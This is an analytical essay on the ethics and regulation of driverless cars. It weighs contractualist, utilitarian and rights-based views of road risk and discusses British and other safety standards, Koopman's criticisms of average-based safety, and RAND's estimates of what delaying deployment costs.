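Ex ante reasoning seems to allow some terrible policies. Suppose a state picked a few people at random each year for painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research saved enough lives, everyone's prospects would improve, and nobody would have grounds to complain before the draw.

Frick answers with a decomposition test, as Suikkanen (2019) reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. We divide a policy into the separate voluntary actions that carry it out, and each action must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone does it. In the medical lottery, the draw passes this test, but strapping down a particular person who is begging to leave fails it. By then she has nothing to gain, so the doctor can't tell her that the experiment is in her interest.

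Driverless cars seem to pass this test. From the time the city issues a permit to the time the company sends out its cars, everyone nearby is safer at each point than they would be among human drivers, and nobody has to choose a particular person and then run them over.

But a service can pass on the day it starts and fail later. Suppose the company discovers that its software doesn't recognise one type of wheelchair, that 1,000 people in the city use it, and that all 15 of the new deaths are among them. Each user's added risk of death is about 1 in 67 a year. The total is still 20 deaths, far below 100. But sending the cars out the next morning is a new decision, and the company can't justify it to the wheelchair users. A regulator who relies on ex ante reasoning therefore needs prompt reports of such discoveries and the power to suspend a permit.

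### Numbers that come back in

Rüger argues that Frick has reintroduced aggregation without noticing. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will permanently disfigure the hostages but kill nobody. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. Disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10.

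If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because none of the other 25 stands to lose nearly as much. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of remaining at 10, for an expected value of about 9.62. If he shoots at the other boxes, each has a 1 in 26 chance of 10 and a 25 in 26 chance of 9.5, for an expected value of about 9.52. Shooting at the ordinary box is therefore better for everyone beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist must let the person in it die to spare 25 people their scars.

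Rüger can't see why painting the boxes black should change the answer. Adding more hostages makes the death seem less bad because it lowers each person's chance of dying, but the death is just as bad for the person who dies.

Frick could reply that this is what it means to judge by people's prospects. That reply is consistent, but it makes ex ante contractualism much less protective than it first appears. The theory would also permit the cars that saved nobody and gave 600,000 riders ten minutes a day. They would add 15 in a million to each resident's yearly risk, an average loss of 3.5 waking hours a year, while a rider who had to do without them would lose about 61 hours, so even a resident who never rode would have the weaker complaint. Endörfer describes the same result for air travel, where falling debris endangers people who live under flight paths and never fly.

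The objection to weighing many small gains against a few deaths counts for less against the city's original permit, because the permit prevents some deaths as well as causing others. An ex ante contractualist can reach that conclusion without accepting anyone's death in exchange for many small comforts.

### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view while avoiding Rüger's result by asking whether a victim's fate is already settled when we decide. He borrows two cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In both, the government can deal with a deadly comet in one of two ways. One would make a Florida man lose his leg, and the other would expose 40 million Californians to a hazard that will kill exactly one of them.

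In the first case, the hazard is dust that kills only the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. We don't know who she is, but the dust would certainly kill her. Steuwer counts her complaint in full and so concludes that the man should lose his leg. In the second, a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim. Before the spin, no particular person is certain to die and each Californian has a 1 in 40 million risk, so Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel.

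Most road victims are probably more like the wheel's victim. When a regulator signs a permit, who will die still depends on who steps off the kerb at what moment and on many other things that aren't yet settled. The wheelchair users are closer to the Californian with the predisposition. The fault in the software already puts them in far more danger than their neighbours, whether or not anyone knows about it, though they aren't certain to die.

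On Frick's view, complaints depend on what we know, so nobody has one while the fault is undiscovered and each resident's risk still seems to be 1 in 50,000. This could reward a company for not looking for faults. Frick partly answers this, because he defends acting in ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect people to spend. Testing the software on wheelchairs is cheap, so a company that skipped the test couldn't use that defence. Steuwer's view supports the wheelchair users more directly, since it implies that they had a strong complaint from the first day, even if nobody was in a position to make it.

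### Judging by what happens to people

An ex post contractualist gives a death full weight, however unlikely it was beforehand. If we know that a policy will kill somebody, that person has a complaint based on losing their life, even though we can't say who they are. With 15 deaths expected in a year, and assuming that they happen independently, the chance of none is about 1 in 3 million. The regulator can therefore be practically certain that some people will die who would have lived if the city had refused.

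No one can have a stronger complaint against the permit than those 15, and if we considered only that complaint, we would have to keep the cars off the road. We would also have to end ordinary driving, because human drivers kill 100 people a year in the city, and each of them loses more than anyone who would have to take the tram instead. Endörfer makes the same point about air travel: if we can expect falling debris to injure even one person severely, that injury outweighs each traveller's lost holiday. He adds that ex post contractualists needn't forbid every tiny risk, only those spread over so many people that somebody will probably suffer the harm. City traffic clearly poses that kind of risk.

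Scanlon tried to avoid this by allowing risky activities when people take reasonable precautions. James doubts that this works within the ex post view. The burden of further precautions counts against the victim's complaint, but it is hard to see how that burden could outweigh an early death.

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the principles contractualists offer are disguised forms of aggregation. The rest, she argues, work only in a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct.

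If the city refuses, human drivers will kill 95 people who would otherwise have lived, and each of them has as strong a complaint as each of the 15. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon favours the larger group, which here is the 95. He argues that otherwise a member of that group could object that his presence had made no difference. Suikkanen notes that philosophers have both attacked and defended this argument, which looks rather like simply counting the people on each side.

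An ex post contractualist can therefore accept replacing human drivers with driverless cars, but still has trouble explaining why a city may allow either. If a city could close its streets to cars without anyone dying as a result, this view would seem to require it.

### Two repairs

Suikkanen reports the philosopher Sune Holm's answer that activities such as aviation also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would give some people complaints as strong as those of the people these activities kill. Cars carry patients, medicine and food, and some residents of a city without them would die. This argument is a good defence of ambulances, but it is harder to extend to somebody driving to the cinema, since a city could keep ambulances and ban other cars.

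Holm's answer suits driverless cars better than most other risky activities because the cars cause and prevent deaths in the same traffic. We therefore don't need a long chain of causes to explain how they save lives.

Suikkanen makes a larger change. He keeps the ex post viewpoint but adds a second kind of complaint, about having had to live with a risk. In his example, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can complain about being endangered whether or not the gun fires, and if it fires, he can also complain about being shot. The two complaints can be added together because they belong to the same person.

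For the city, his method gives this comparison:

| | One of the 95 | One of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Dies, after living with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | Lives with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Driverless cars | Lives with a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year | Dies, after living with a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year |

The worst complaint under either system involves a death, but with human drivers it also involves a larger risk than with driverless cars. Driverless cars are therefore preferable without anyone having to count the people in each group, which is an attractive result for a contractualist.

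The method is less impressive when the harms differ. In the vaccine case, Suikkanen has to show that a child with a paralysed leg can have a stronger complaint than a child who dies. He argues that the first child also lived under a policy that made paralysis certain, while the second faced only a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. This works if we give risk enough weight, but the certain risk of paralysis and the paralysis itself seem to be nearly the same burden counted twice. Suikkanen grants that we can set the weight to match almost any view about such cases. He counts this flexibility in his theory's favour, but it would be less helpful to a regulator who doesn't already have a view.

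Steuwer raises another problem for ex post views, which matters for driverless cars because a software fault can affect every car at once. His example is a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise kills nobody. On the road, we could compare a fleet that kills 15 extra people every year with one that kills none in nine years out of ten and 150 in the tenth. The two fleets have the same expected number of deaths and pose the same risk to each resident.

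With the first fleet, somebody is almost certain to die, so the worst-off person's complaint counts in full. With the second, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that anyone will die, so an ex post contractualist who discounts for that would find this fleet much easier to justify. This seems backwards, or at least not a reason to prefer the second fleet. To treat the two alike, the contractualist would have to add up the discounted complaints of the 150. Steuwer argues that the contractualist would then have no reason not to add up the World Cup viewers' complaints against Jones.

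### Whether a regulator who grants permission kills anyone

Comparing 95 deaths with 15 assumes that a death counts the same however it comes about. But most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones, even though four more people would survive.

If this applied to the city, the 15 killings might outweigh the 95 failures to save. Each killing would have to count more than about 6.3 times as much as a failure to save (95 ÷ 15). Someone who believes in a strict right not to be killed would reject any such ratio and forbid the cars even if they killed 15 people and saved 10,000.

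The distinction applies most naturally to the company, because its software drives the car into the pedestrian. If the company had never launched the service, human drivers would have caused all the deaths.

A regulator is in a different position, because it gives permission either way. The state already licenses human drivers, builds the roads and sets the speed limits. If permitting a death counts as killing, the regulator kills 100 people a year now and would kill 20 if driverless cars took over. If it doesn't, the regulator kills nobody either way, so neither answer gives it a reason to refuse. To find one, we would have to hold the regulator responsible for deaths caused by software but not for deaths caused by the drivers it licenses.

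A regulator who refuses a permit stops someone else from preventing deaths, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than failing to attempt a rescue yourself. This lifeguard would kill 15 people on the beach on his way to saving 95 swimmers, so holding him back isn't obviously wrong, but the regulator has still intervened.

The company still has to explain why it isn't like the surgeon. It can't just say that it lowered everyone's risk, because a lottery that took organs from randomly chosen healthy people might do the same. A better answer is that the surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five, while the company doesn't need anyone to die, since the 95 would be just as safe if all 15 had jumped clear.

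Philosophers dispute how much this difference matters morally. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why we may accept exposing people to risks of harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. But he finds it difficult to say what "directly" means, especially if we can't justify treating intended harms differently from those that are only foreseen. James notes that Scanlon came to reject the idea that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Frick's test draws some of the same distinctions without mentioning intentions. The surgeon has to do something to a particular person who can only lose by it, and the company doesn't, unless it keeps driving after finding a fault like the one with the wheelchairs.

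Rights-based views also differ over which right people have. If people have a right not to have their risk increased, nobody in the city can complain, because everyone's risk falls. If they have a strict right not to be killed, the company may not run its service, even if it lowers everyone's risk. But that right would also forbid human driving, which is more dangerous. The difference between killing and failing to save therefore seems to me a better reason to demand more care from companies than to refuse them permission. A city that ran its own robotaxis would have to meet the same demand.

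### When cyclists lose

Suppose the total is still 20 deaths, but the danger no longer falls evenly. Deaths among the city's 50,000 cyclists rise from 10 a year to 15.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with driverless cars | Change in each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 cyclists | 10 | 15 | Up by 10 in 100,000 |
| 950,000 others | 90 | 5 | Down by about 9 in 100,000 |

Some of the verdicts change:

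| View | Everyone gains | Cyclists lose |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Permit | Permit |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permit | Refuse, narrowly |
| Ex post contractualism, with numbers breaking ties | Permit | Permit |
| Suikkanen's version | Permit | Depends on whose risk counts |
| A right against increased risk | Permit | Refuse |
| A strict right not to be killed | Refuse | Refuse |

If the cars still save 95 people and kill 15, a utilitarian counts 80 fewer deaths, and an ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties weighs the same deaths on each side as before. Neither has any reason to care that most of the victims are now cyclists.

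The argument from Ann no longer works for an ex ante contractualist, because someone who cared only about one cyclist would refuse the cars. A cyclist can object to an extra risk of 10 in 100,000, and everyone else can object to losing a reduction of about 9 in 100,000. The cyclist's complaint is slightly stronger, so the city must refuse the cars and let 80 more people die each year. If cyclists' deaths rose to only 14 and the others' to 6, the cyclist's added risk would be 8 in 100,000, and the city could go ahead. It is hard to believe that one death should decide whether the city may allow the cars.

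Frick faces the same difficulty in a case about miners. One man is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. That would save about two lives, but Frick thinks we should rescue the trapped man because his complaint is far greater than any other miner's. With 1,000 other miners, the money would save about 20 lives, and with a million, 20,000. Frick accepts that at some point we should let the man die, and that contractualism alone can't explain why, so he adds a separate reason, the effect on people's well-being in general.

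He could likewise say here that the cyclists have the strongest complaint but that 80 lives outweigh it. Rüger objects that this amounts to appealing to utilitarianism whenever contractualism gives an unwelcome answer, and that ex post contractualists could do the same. The criticism of the theory is fair, though a regulator may not mind having two kinds of reason. Even if the cyclists' complaint is outweighed, it is still a reason to do something for them.

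Suikkanen's version depends on how we measure risk. He mainly uses people's risk as members of the general population, which still falls to 1 in 50,000. If we use the cyclists' own risk, the worst complaint under driverless cars is a death plus a yearly risk of 30 in 100,000, compared with a death plus 20 in 100,000 under human drivers, so driverless cars are the worse option. A right against increased risk also protects the cyclists. So does Hansson's requirement that a system of risks work to each person's advantage, unless the cyclists gain from the cars in some other way.

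John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the underlying conflict as one between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

The conflict partly depends on whether the cyclists are always the same people. Suppose everyone in the city cycled for four years of an 80-year life and travelled in other ways for the rest. At any time, 50,000 people would be cyclists, but each resident's lifetime risk of dying on the road would fall from 1 in 125 to 1 in 625. Nobody would then have a complaint about their life as a whole, whereas someone who cycles for decades because she can't afford a car would.

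A city also has more than two options. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk when a lower one would bring a similar benefit. Suppose the city required the cars to slow down and wait behind cyclists, and this brought cyclists' deaths back to 10 while raising everyone else's from 5 to 8. The total would be 18, so even a utilitarian would want the requirement.

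The choice is harder if the condition raises the other group's deaths to 15. The total is then 25, so the city accepts five more deaths a year to keep cyclists no worse off than before. A utilitarian would drop the condition. An ex ante contractualist would keep it, because each cyclist avoids an added risk of 10 in 100,000 and everyone else takes on only about 1 in 100,000. Keeping it seems right, since the others are still far safer than they were among human drivers. But if the condition raised total deaths by 50 a year, each cyclist's complaint would still be larger than anyone else's, at 10 in 100,000 against about 6, and very few people would think that was enough reason to keep it.

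## How safe is safe enough, and what waiting costs

A city that has decided to protect its cyclists must still judge whether a particular company's cars are safe enough to start operating. It has to decide before the cars have driven many miles without a person ready to take over. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that developers can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it. A rule that required absolute safety could therefore keep driverless cars off the road for good.

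### Five standards a regulator could set

| Standard | What someone has to show before launch | Who shows it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | A lower crash rate than the human benchmark | In the United States, mostly the company to itself |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | That the car drives as such a person would | In Britain, the developer to the transport secretary |
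| Positive risk balance | Less total harm than the driving the cars would replace | The developer to the licensing authority |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | That any further precaution would cost far more than it is worth | The developer to a safety regulator |
| No group made worse off | No higher risk for any group of road users than it faces now | The developer to the regulator, with figures for each group |

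Being as safe as the average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose that sober, attentive people do 95 percent of a city's driving and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while drunk or distracted people do the other 5 percent and have 42. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 42, or 4 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car that matched this average would have injury crashes twice as often as a sober, attentive driver.

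The standard of **a careful and competent driver** is therefore higher. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes it mainly as a way of driving: anticipating hazards, keeping control, obeying traffic rules, dealing safely with other people and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority makes this more exact by looking for the skill of someone who could be admitted to the training course for driving examiners.

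**Positive risk balance** comes from the German government's ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated driving is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It differs from the first standard because the car may not replace an average driver. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen warn about what they call a risk subsidy (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, 2024). A new driverless car might beat the average only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car might have been safer still.

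**As low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP, is the usual test in British safety law. English judges set it out in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose better sensors would cost a fleet £1 million a year and prevent one death every four years, or £4 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensors. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy them, because a cost of twice the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. A company whose cars are already safer than human drivers would still have to make improvements that meet this test. But ALARP alone could allow a dangerous car if making it safer were too expensive, so it needs an upper limit on risk as well.

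**No group made worse off** was the first recommendation of a 2020 European Commission report on driverless cars. According to Koopman and Widen, the report also called for the cars to help correct existing inequalities in risk. The first three standards could all allow the cars in the city where cyclists' deaths rise from 10 to 15 while total deaths fall from 100 to 20, but this one would not.

### How far Britain has got

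British law combines several of these standards. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the cars than without them. The draft statement adds that the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This wording is weaker than the European recommendation, since it seems to permit a proportionate increase.

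By December 2026 the standard was in the Act, but ministers could not yet use it to authorise a car. The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed in September. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. In a letter to MPs, the minister at the Department for Transport (2026) expected the full framework by late 2027.

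A separate permit scheme for passenger services, open since 15 May 2026, allows trials with nobody at the wheel. No company had completed even the scheme's first stage in London by early September, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under an ordinary minicab licence, which requires a human driver. *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the drivers were still aboard on 1 November.

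The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because small trials can't produce enough data and police records are unreliable in some areas. The first reason is strong. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 576 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better than that. A trial of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 115 years to cover that distance.

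Examiners will therefore watch how the cars drive, and the department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will make the roads safer. That is plausible but untested. Eighteen-year-olds who pass a driving test still crash more than older drivers. ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for objective measures and clear rules about evidence. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is also unconvinced that results from American cities will hold on London's streets. That matters because the government needs the consent of London's transport authority to issue a passenger permit there.

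Other countries are moving toward similar standards. A United Nations regulation also uses the phrase "competent and careful human driver" and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is free of unreasonable risk. China's rules, due in July 2027, will require manufacturers to make their cars as safe as human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

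### What a company can prove before launch

The smaller the improvement a regulator asks for, the harder it is to check. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 347 such crashes over 92 million miles, and a car with 10 percent fewer would have about 312, a difference barely too large to attribute to chance. The same check for deaths, at the American rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, would take about 29 billion miles. For a car with 80 percent fewer injury crashes, about 3 million miles could be enough to show that it has fewer than human drivers.

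A company can rarely prove that its cars are "slightly better than average" until they are in very wide use. A regulator therefore has a practical reason to ask for a large margin, even if a small one would be morally sufficient. *Ten Times Safer*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, discusses a tenfold threshold and suggests that a regulator has chosen the right threshold when some systems can meet it and others can't. Such a threshold would help separate good companies from bad ones, but it could still be too high or too low. Waymo's cars would pass a tenfold test for serious injuries, where their rate is about a twentieth of the human rate, but fail it for injuries of any kind, where their rate is nearly a fifth of the human rate.

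Until a driverless car has a record on the road, a regulator relies on tests, in practice largely the company's own. Waymo has published the criteria its staff use to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. The criteria cover hazards in the hardware and software, cybersecurity, collision avoidance in staged and simulated conflicts, the predicted crash rate, obedience to traffic rules, and monitoring once the cars are in service. In the collision-avoidance tests, staff compare the software with a model of an imaginary driver who is never impaired and is always watching the danger.

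That is a more demanding standard than the average driver, and the British government notes that such a model may resemble a careful and competent driver. But Koopman objects that the model starts only once a conflict is visible. A careful person slows down beside a crowded playground before any child has moved. Waymo also sets its own pass marks and judges its own results. American federal law doesn't require anyone else to approve a vehicle before launch, although states such as California issue permits.

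The aim of Waymo's review is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces to the car industry's engineering standards. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators apply this idea by looking for particular defects, such as a camera that switches on too late. The most dangerous model on the market can pass if nobody finds a specific fault. He suggests that if a city were filled with cars that drive like average 18-year-olds, its roads could become more dangerous without any specific defect to justify a recall.

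### Koopman's case against the average

Koopman has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, and he thinks being safer than human drivers on average is necessary but not enough. He asks us to imagine that all American cars become driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects few people to accept this as a success.

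He would add further conditions, and a company would have to meet all of them. Three matter most here.

A driverless car shouldn't drive carelessly. If a human driver could lose their licence for something, the car shouldn't do it either. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", since courts don't excuse a crash because of somebody's good record elsewhere.

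**No risk shifted onto vulnerable people.** Deaths shouldn't fall among passengers while they rise among pedestrians, children or road workers.

A company should fix a pattern of similar failures when it reasonably can. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is such a pattern even though nobody was hurt.

He also rejects blame as the main measure. If other drivers keep running into robotaxis that brake for no visible reason, the street is more dangerous even if the robotaxis are never at fault. He and Widen want driverless cars to have lower rates than human drivers for both at-fault crashes and crashes overall.

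Koopman supports his school-zone example by asking which headline would win, "30,000 lives saved" or one about dead children. This is evidence of what the public would accept, but the public may be wrong to refuse. His point about courts is also weaker than it seems, because a court decides who is liable for one crash, while a regulator decides whether a whole service should run. A company can owe damages for a crash without having to close.

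There is a better reason for his conditions than headlines. Once a company knows that its cars endanger children in school zones, sending them out again is a new decision, which it must justify to those children's parents. It can't point to the other lives its cars save to justify leaving a fault it could have fixed.

### The reply that conditions cost lives

If applied strictly, Koopman's conditions would keep his imaginary fleet off the road, and human drivers would kill 30,000 more people a year. Slotkin, the neurosurgeon who compared robotaxis to a drug trial that ought to end early, makes this kind of objection in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He argues that people's belief that they drive better than average is slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

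How much harm a condition causes depends on how a regulator responds when a company breaks it. Take the city where human drivers kill 20 people a year and driverless cars would kill 5, and suppose that one defect causes 2 of those 5 deaths. Suspending the whole fleet for six months while engineers fix it would mean 10 deaths instead of 2.5. If the defect matters mainly near schools at certain hours, keeping the cars away at those times might prevent nearly all the deaths it causes while losing very little of the cars' benefit. Koopman's conditions are much easier to defend when a regulator enforces them with narrow restrictions like this than when it stops the service after every breach.

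That won't always work, because engineers may not know what causes a pattern, or it may appear on every street. The regulator then has to choose between tolerating the pattern and accepting the deaths that a suspension would allow.

Airbags are a useful precedent. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by 2009 and that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 by 2017. The country kept its airbags while engineers redesigned them to reduce the danger to people sitting out of position. This history supports both introducing a safety technology before it is perfect and continuing to reduce the deaths it causes. The comparison is imperfect because an airbag mainly endangers people in its own car rather than others on the road.

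### RAND's sums on early and late launch

The best-known estimate of how waiting affects road deaths comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Enemy of Good* compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. It found no case in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, and some in which it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

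*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that works out what follows from a user's guesses. Users choose how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of these things.

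RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios they ran:

- Driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than people. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer, and by 2060 they do 80 percent of all driving. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
- The cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect. Buyers take to them faster, and they reach 80 percent of driving in 30 years instead of 40. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

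The number of lives saved in a year is the number of deaths that human drivers alone would cause, multiplied by the share of driving that software does and by the percentage by which software lowers the death rate for the same amount of driving. If human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths, and software does half the driving with a 90 percent lower death rate, it saves 40,000 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 18,000 lives.

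A rough version of RAND's calculation, which assumes 40,000 deaths every year and that adoption and safety rise linearly, gives smaller totals because RAND assumed that travel would grow. The ratio between the two policies is almost the same, and the rough version makes it easy to try other cases.

| Policy | Lives saved by 2070, rough version | RAND's result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2020, 10 percent safer | 840,000 | 1.1 million |
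| Launch in 2040, 90 percent safer | 432,000 | 580,000 |
| Launch in 2025, 90 percent safer, with fast adoption | 864,000 | |
| Launch in 2020, then a ban from 2025 to 2045 | 303,000 | |

In the first row, only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are still improving. Nearly all the benefit of launching early comes from having more driverless cars on the road decades later. The third row shows that a short wait need not lead to more deaths if the cars improve quickly without mass use and buyers trust them more as a result. Kalra and Groves accepted that such fast improvement could make the two policies about equal, but thought it implausible.

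### Testing RAND's assumptions

The most doubtful assumption, as Kalra and Groves knew, is that early crashes won't turn the public against the cars. Kalra said that a major backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right standard was probably somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect. Groves warned that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

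The table's last row quantifies that fear. It assumes that driverless cars are banned after five years, then reintroduced when they are 90 percent safer, and that they spread quickly from there. In that case, launching early would save fewer lives than waiting until 2040. But even if waiting carried no risk of a ban, launching early would save more lives on average unless the chance of a 20-year ban were above about 76 percent. If a five-year wait also produced nearly perfect cars, even a small chance of a ban would favor waiting.

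Since 2017, serious crashes have stopped individual companies but not the development of driverless cars as a whole. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later gave up its programme. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit and dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never recovered. Waymo kept expanding after both crashes. This is only weak evidence against a general backlash, because no robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has yet clearly caused a death.

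RAND expected driverless cars to improve mainly by driving huge distances in ordinary use, a view that looks weaker now. With a fleet of a few thousand cars, Waymo reached 82 percent fewer injury crashes, past RAND's 75 percent threshold for that kind of crash. So one company seems to have done what RAND thought implausible, at least for injuries. There was less need to put barely better cars on the road than RAND's model implied.

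The cars have also spread far more slowly than in RAND's early scenario. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 16,500 of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance, so delaying a fleet of that size for a year would directly lead to at most two or three more deaths. The larger loss of life would come later, if the delay also held back every later stage of growth.

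Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work. The calculation is simple enough for anyone to check, so any bias is more likely to be in the choice of scenarios than in the arithmetic. A 20-year wait, which few regulators have proposed, makes caution look very harmful.

How much a city gains by waiting depends on the company. Where Waymo has a long record, a city gains little by waiting for better evidence about injuries. But if a newcomer's cars might be 10 percent better than average and a much safer service already runs in the same city, turning the newcomer away would lead to few extra deaths, since many of its riders could use the other service.

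### Is there a duty to deploy?

Some supporters of driverless cars accuse their critics of killing people. They argue that we ought to prevent deaths when we can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, that driverless cars would prevent deaths, and that we therefore ought to deploy them.

This argument is most convincing when made to a regulator, who gives up little by letting a willing company go ahead. A company has no similar duty to start a taxi service, any more than a surgeon has a duty to open a clinic in every town. A government asked to subsidise the cars would have to compare them with everything else the money could buy.

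Cars that crash less per mile prevent deaths only if they replace enough human driving. Koopman would judge them by harm per person in the population rather than per mile, because cheap rides may draw people off buses and trains, which are safer than cars. One of his readers replied that extra travel is valuable in itself, and that society could save lives by strictly enforcing a limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways but wouldn't accept the trade. That is a fair point about the value of travel, but a rider's gain doesn't by itself justify a risk to a pedestrian.

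### Restricting human driving

If driverless cars become much safer than people, the same argument seems to count against letting people drive at all. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that human drivers would then be like drunk robots, and that the law should keep them off public roads. The philosopher William Ratoff has discussed whether people have a right to drive that such a ban would violate.

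Any right to drive is already limited. States refuse licences to children and people with very poor sight, and take them away from drunk drivers, and few people think this violates a basic freedom. Driving also carries a significant risk. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers half a million miles. At the American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that works out to about one death for every 170 such drivers. If software could remove most of that risk, a driver would need a good reason to refuse to use it.

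But part of that risk falls on the driver, and we usually let adults risk their own lives, as when they ride motorcycles or climb mountains. Only the danger to other people is a reason to ban human driving. A ban would hurt a rural nurse with no robotaxi within 50 miles, a plumber who lives out of a van, and the many people who enjoy driving. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies. During the power cut that left Waymos stalled around San Francisco, people with their own cars could still drive home.

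A government can also get some of the benefit without banning human driving. It could require automatic braking, devices that stop a drunk person from starting the car, or limits on speed. If people driving such cars were nearly as safe as software, the case for a ban would mostly disappear. A sensible first step would be to restrict the most dangerous drivers. A court can more easily justify taking away a repeat drunk driver's licence when a robotaxi can take him to work.

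### Saving lives by other means

A duty to prevent deaths doesn't favour driverless cars over other ways of preventing them. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that supporters' constant talk of lives saved has steered discussion of road safety away from the alternatives.

The alternatives have a better record than driverless cars because they have been in use much longer. According to figures that Scanlon and colleagues cite, the American death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, with people driving throughout. At the 1976 rate, the country would have had about 110,000 road deaths in 2024 instead of 39,345. At Britain's rate of one death per 192 million miles, it would have had about 17,000. The United States couldn't copy British roads, cars and habits in a few years, but the comparison shows how much safer human driving can be.

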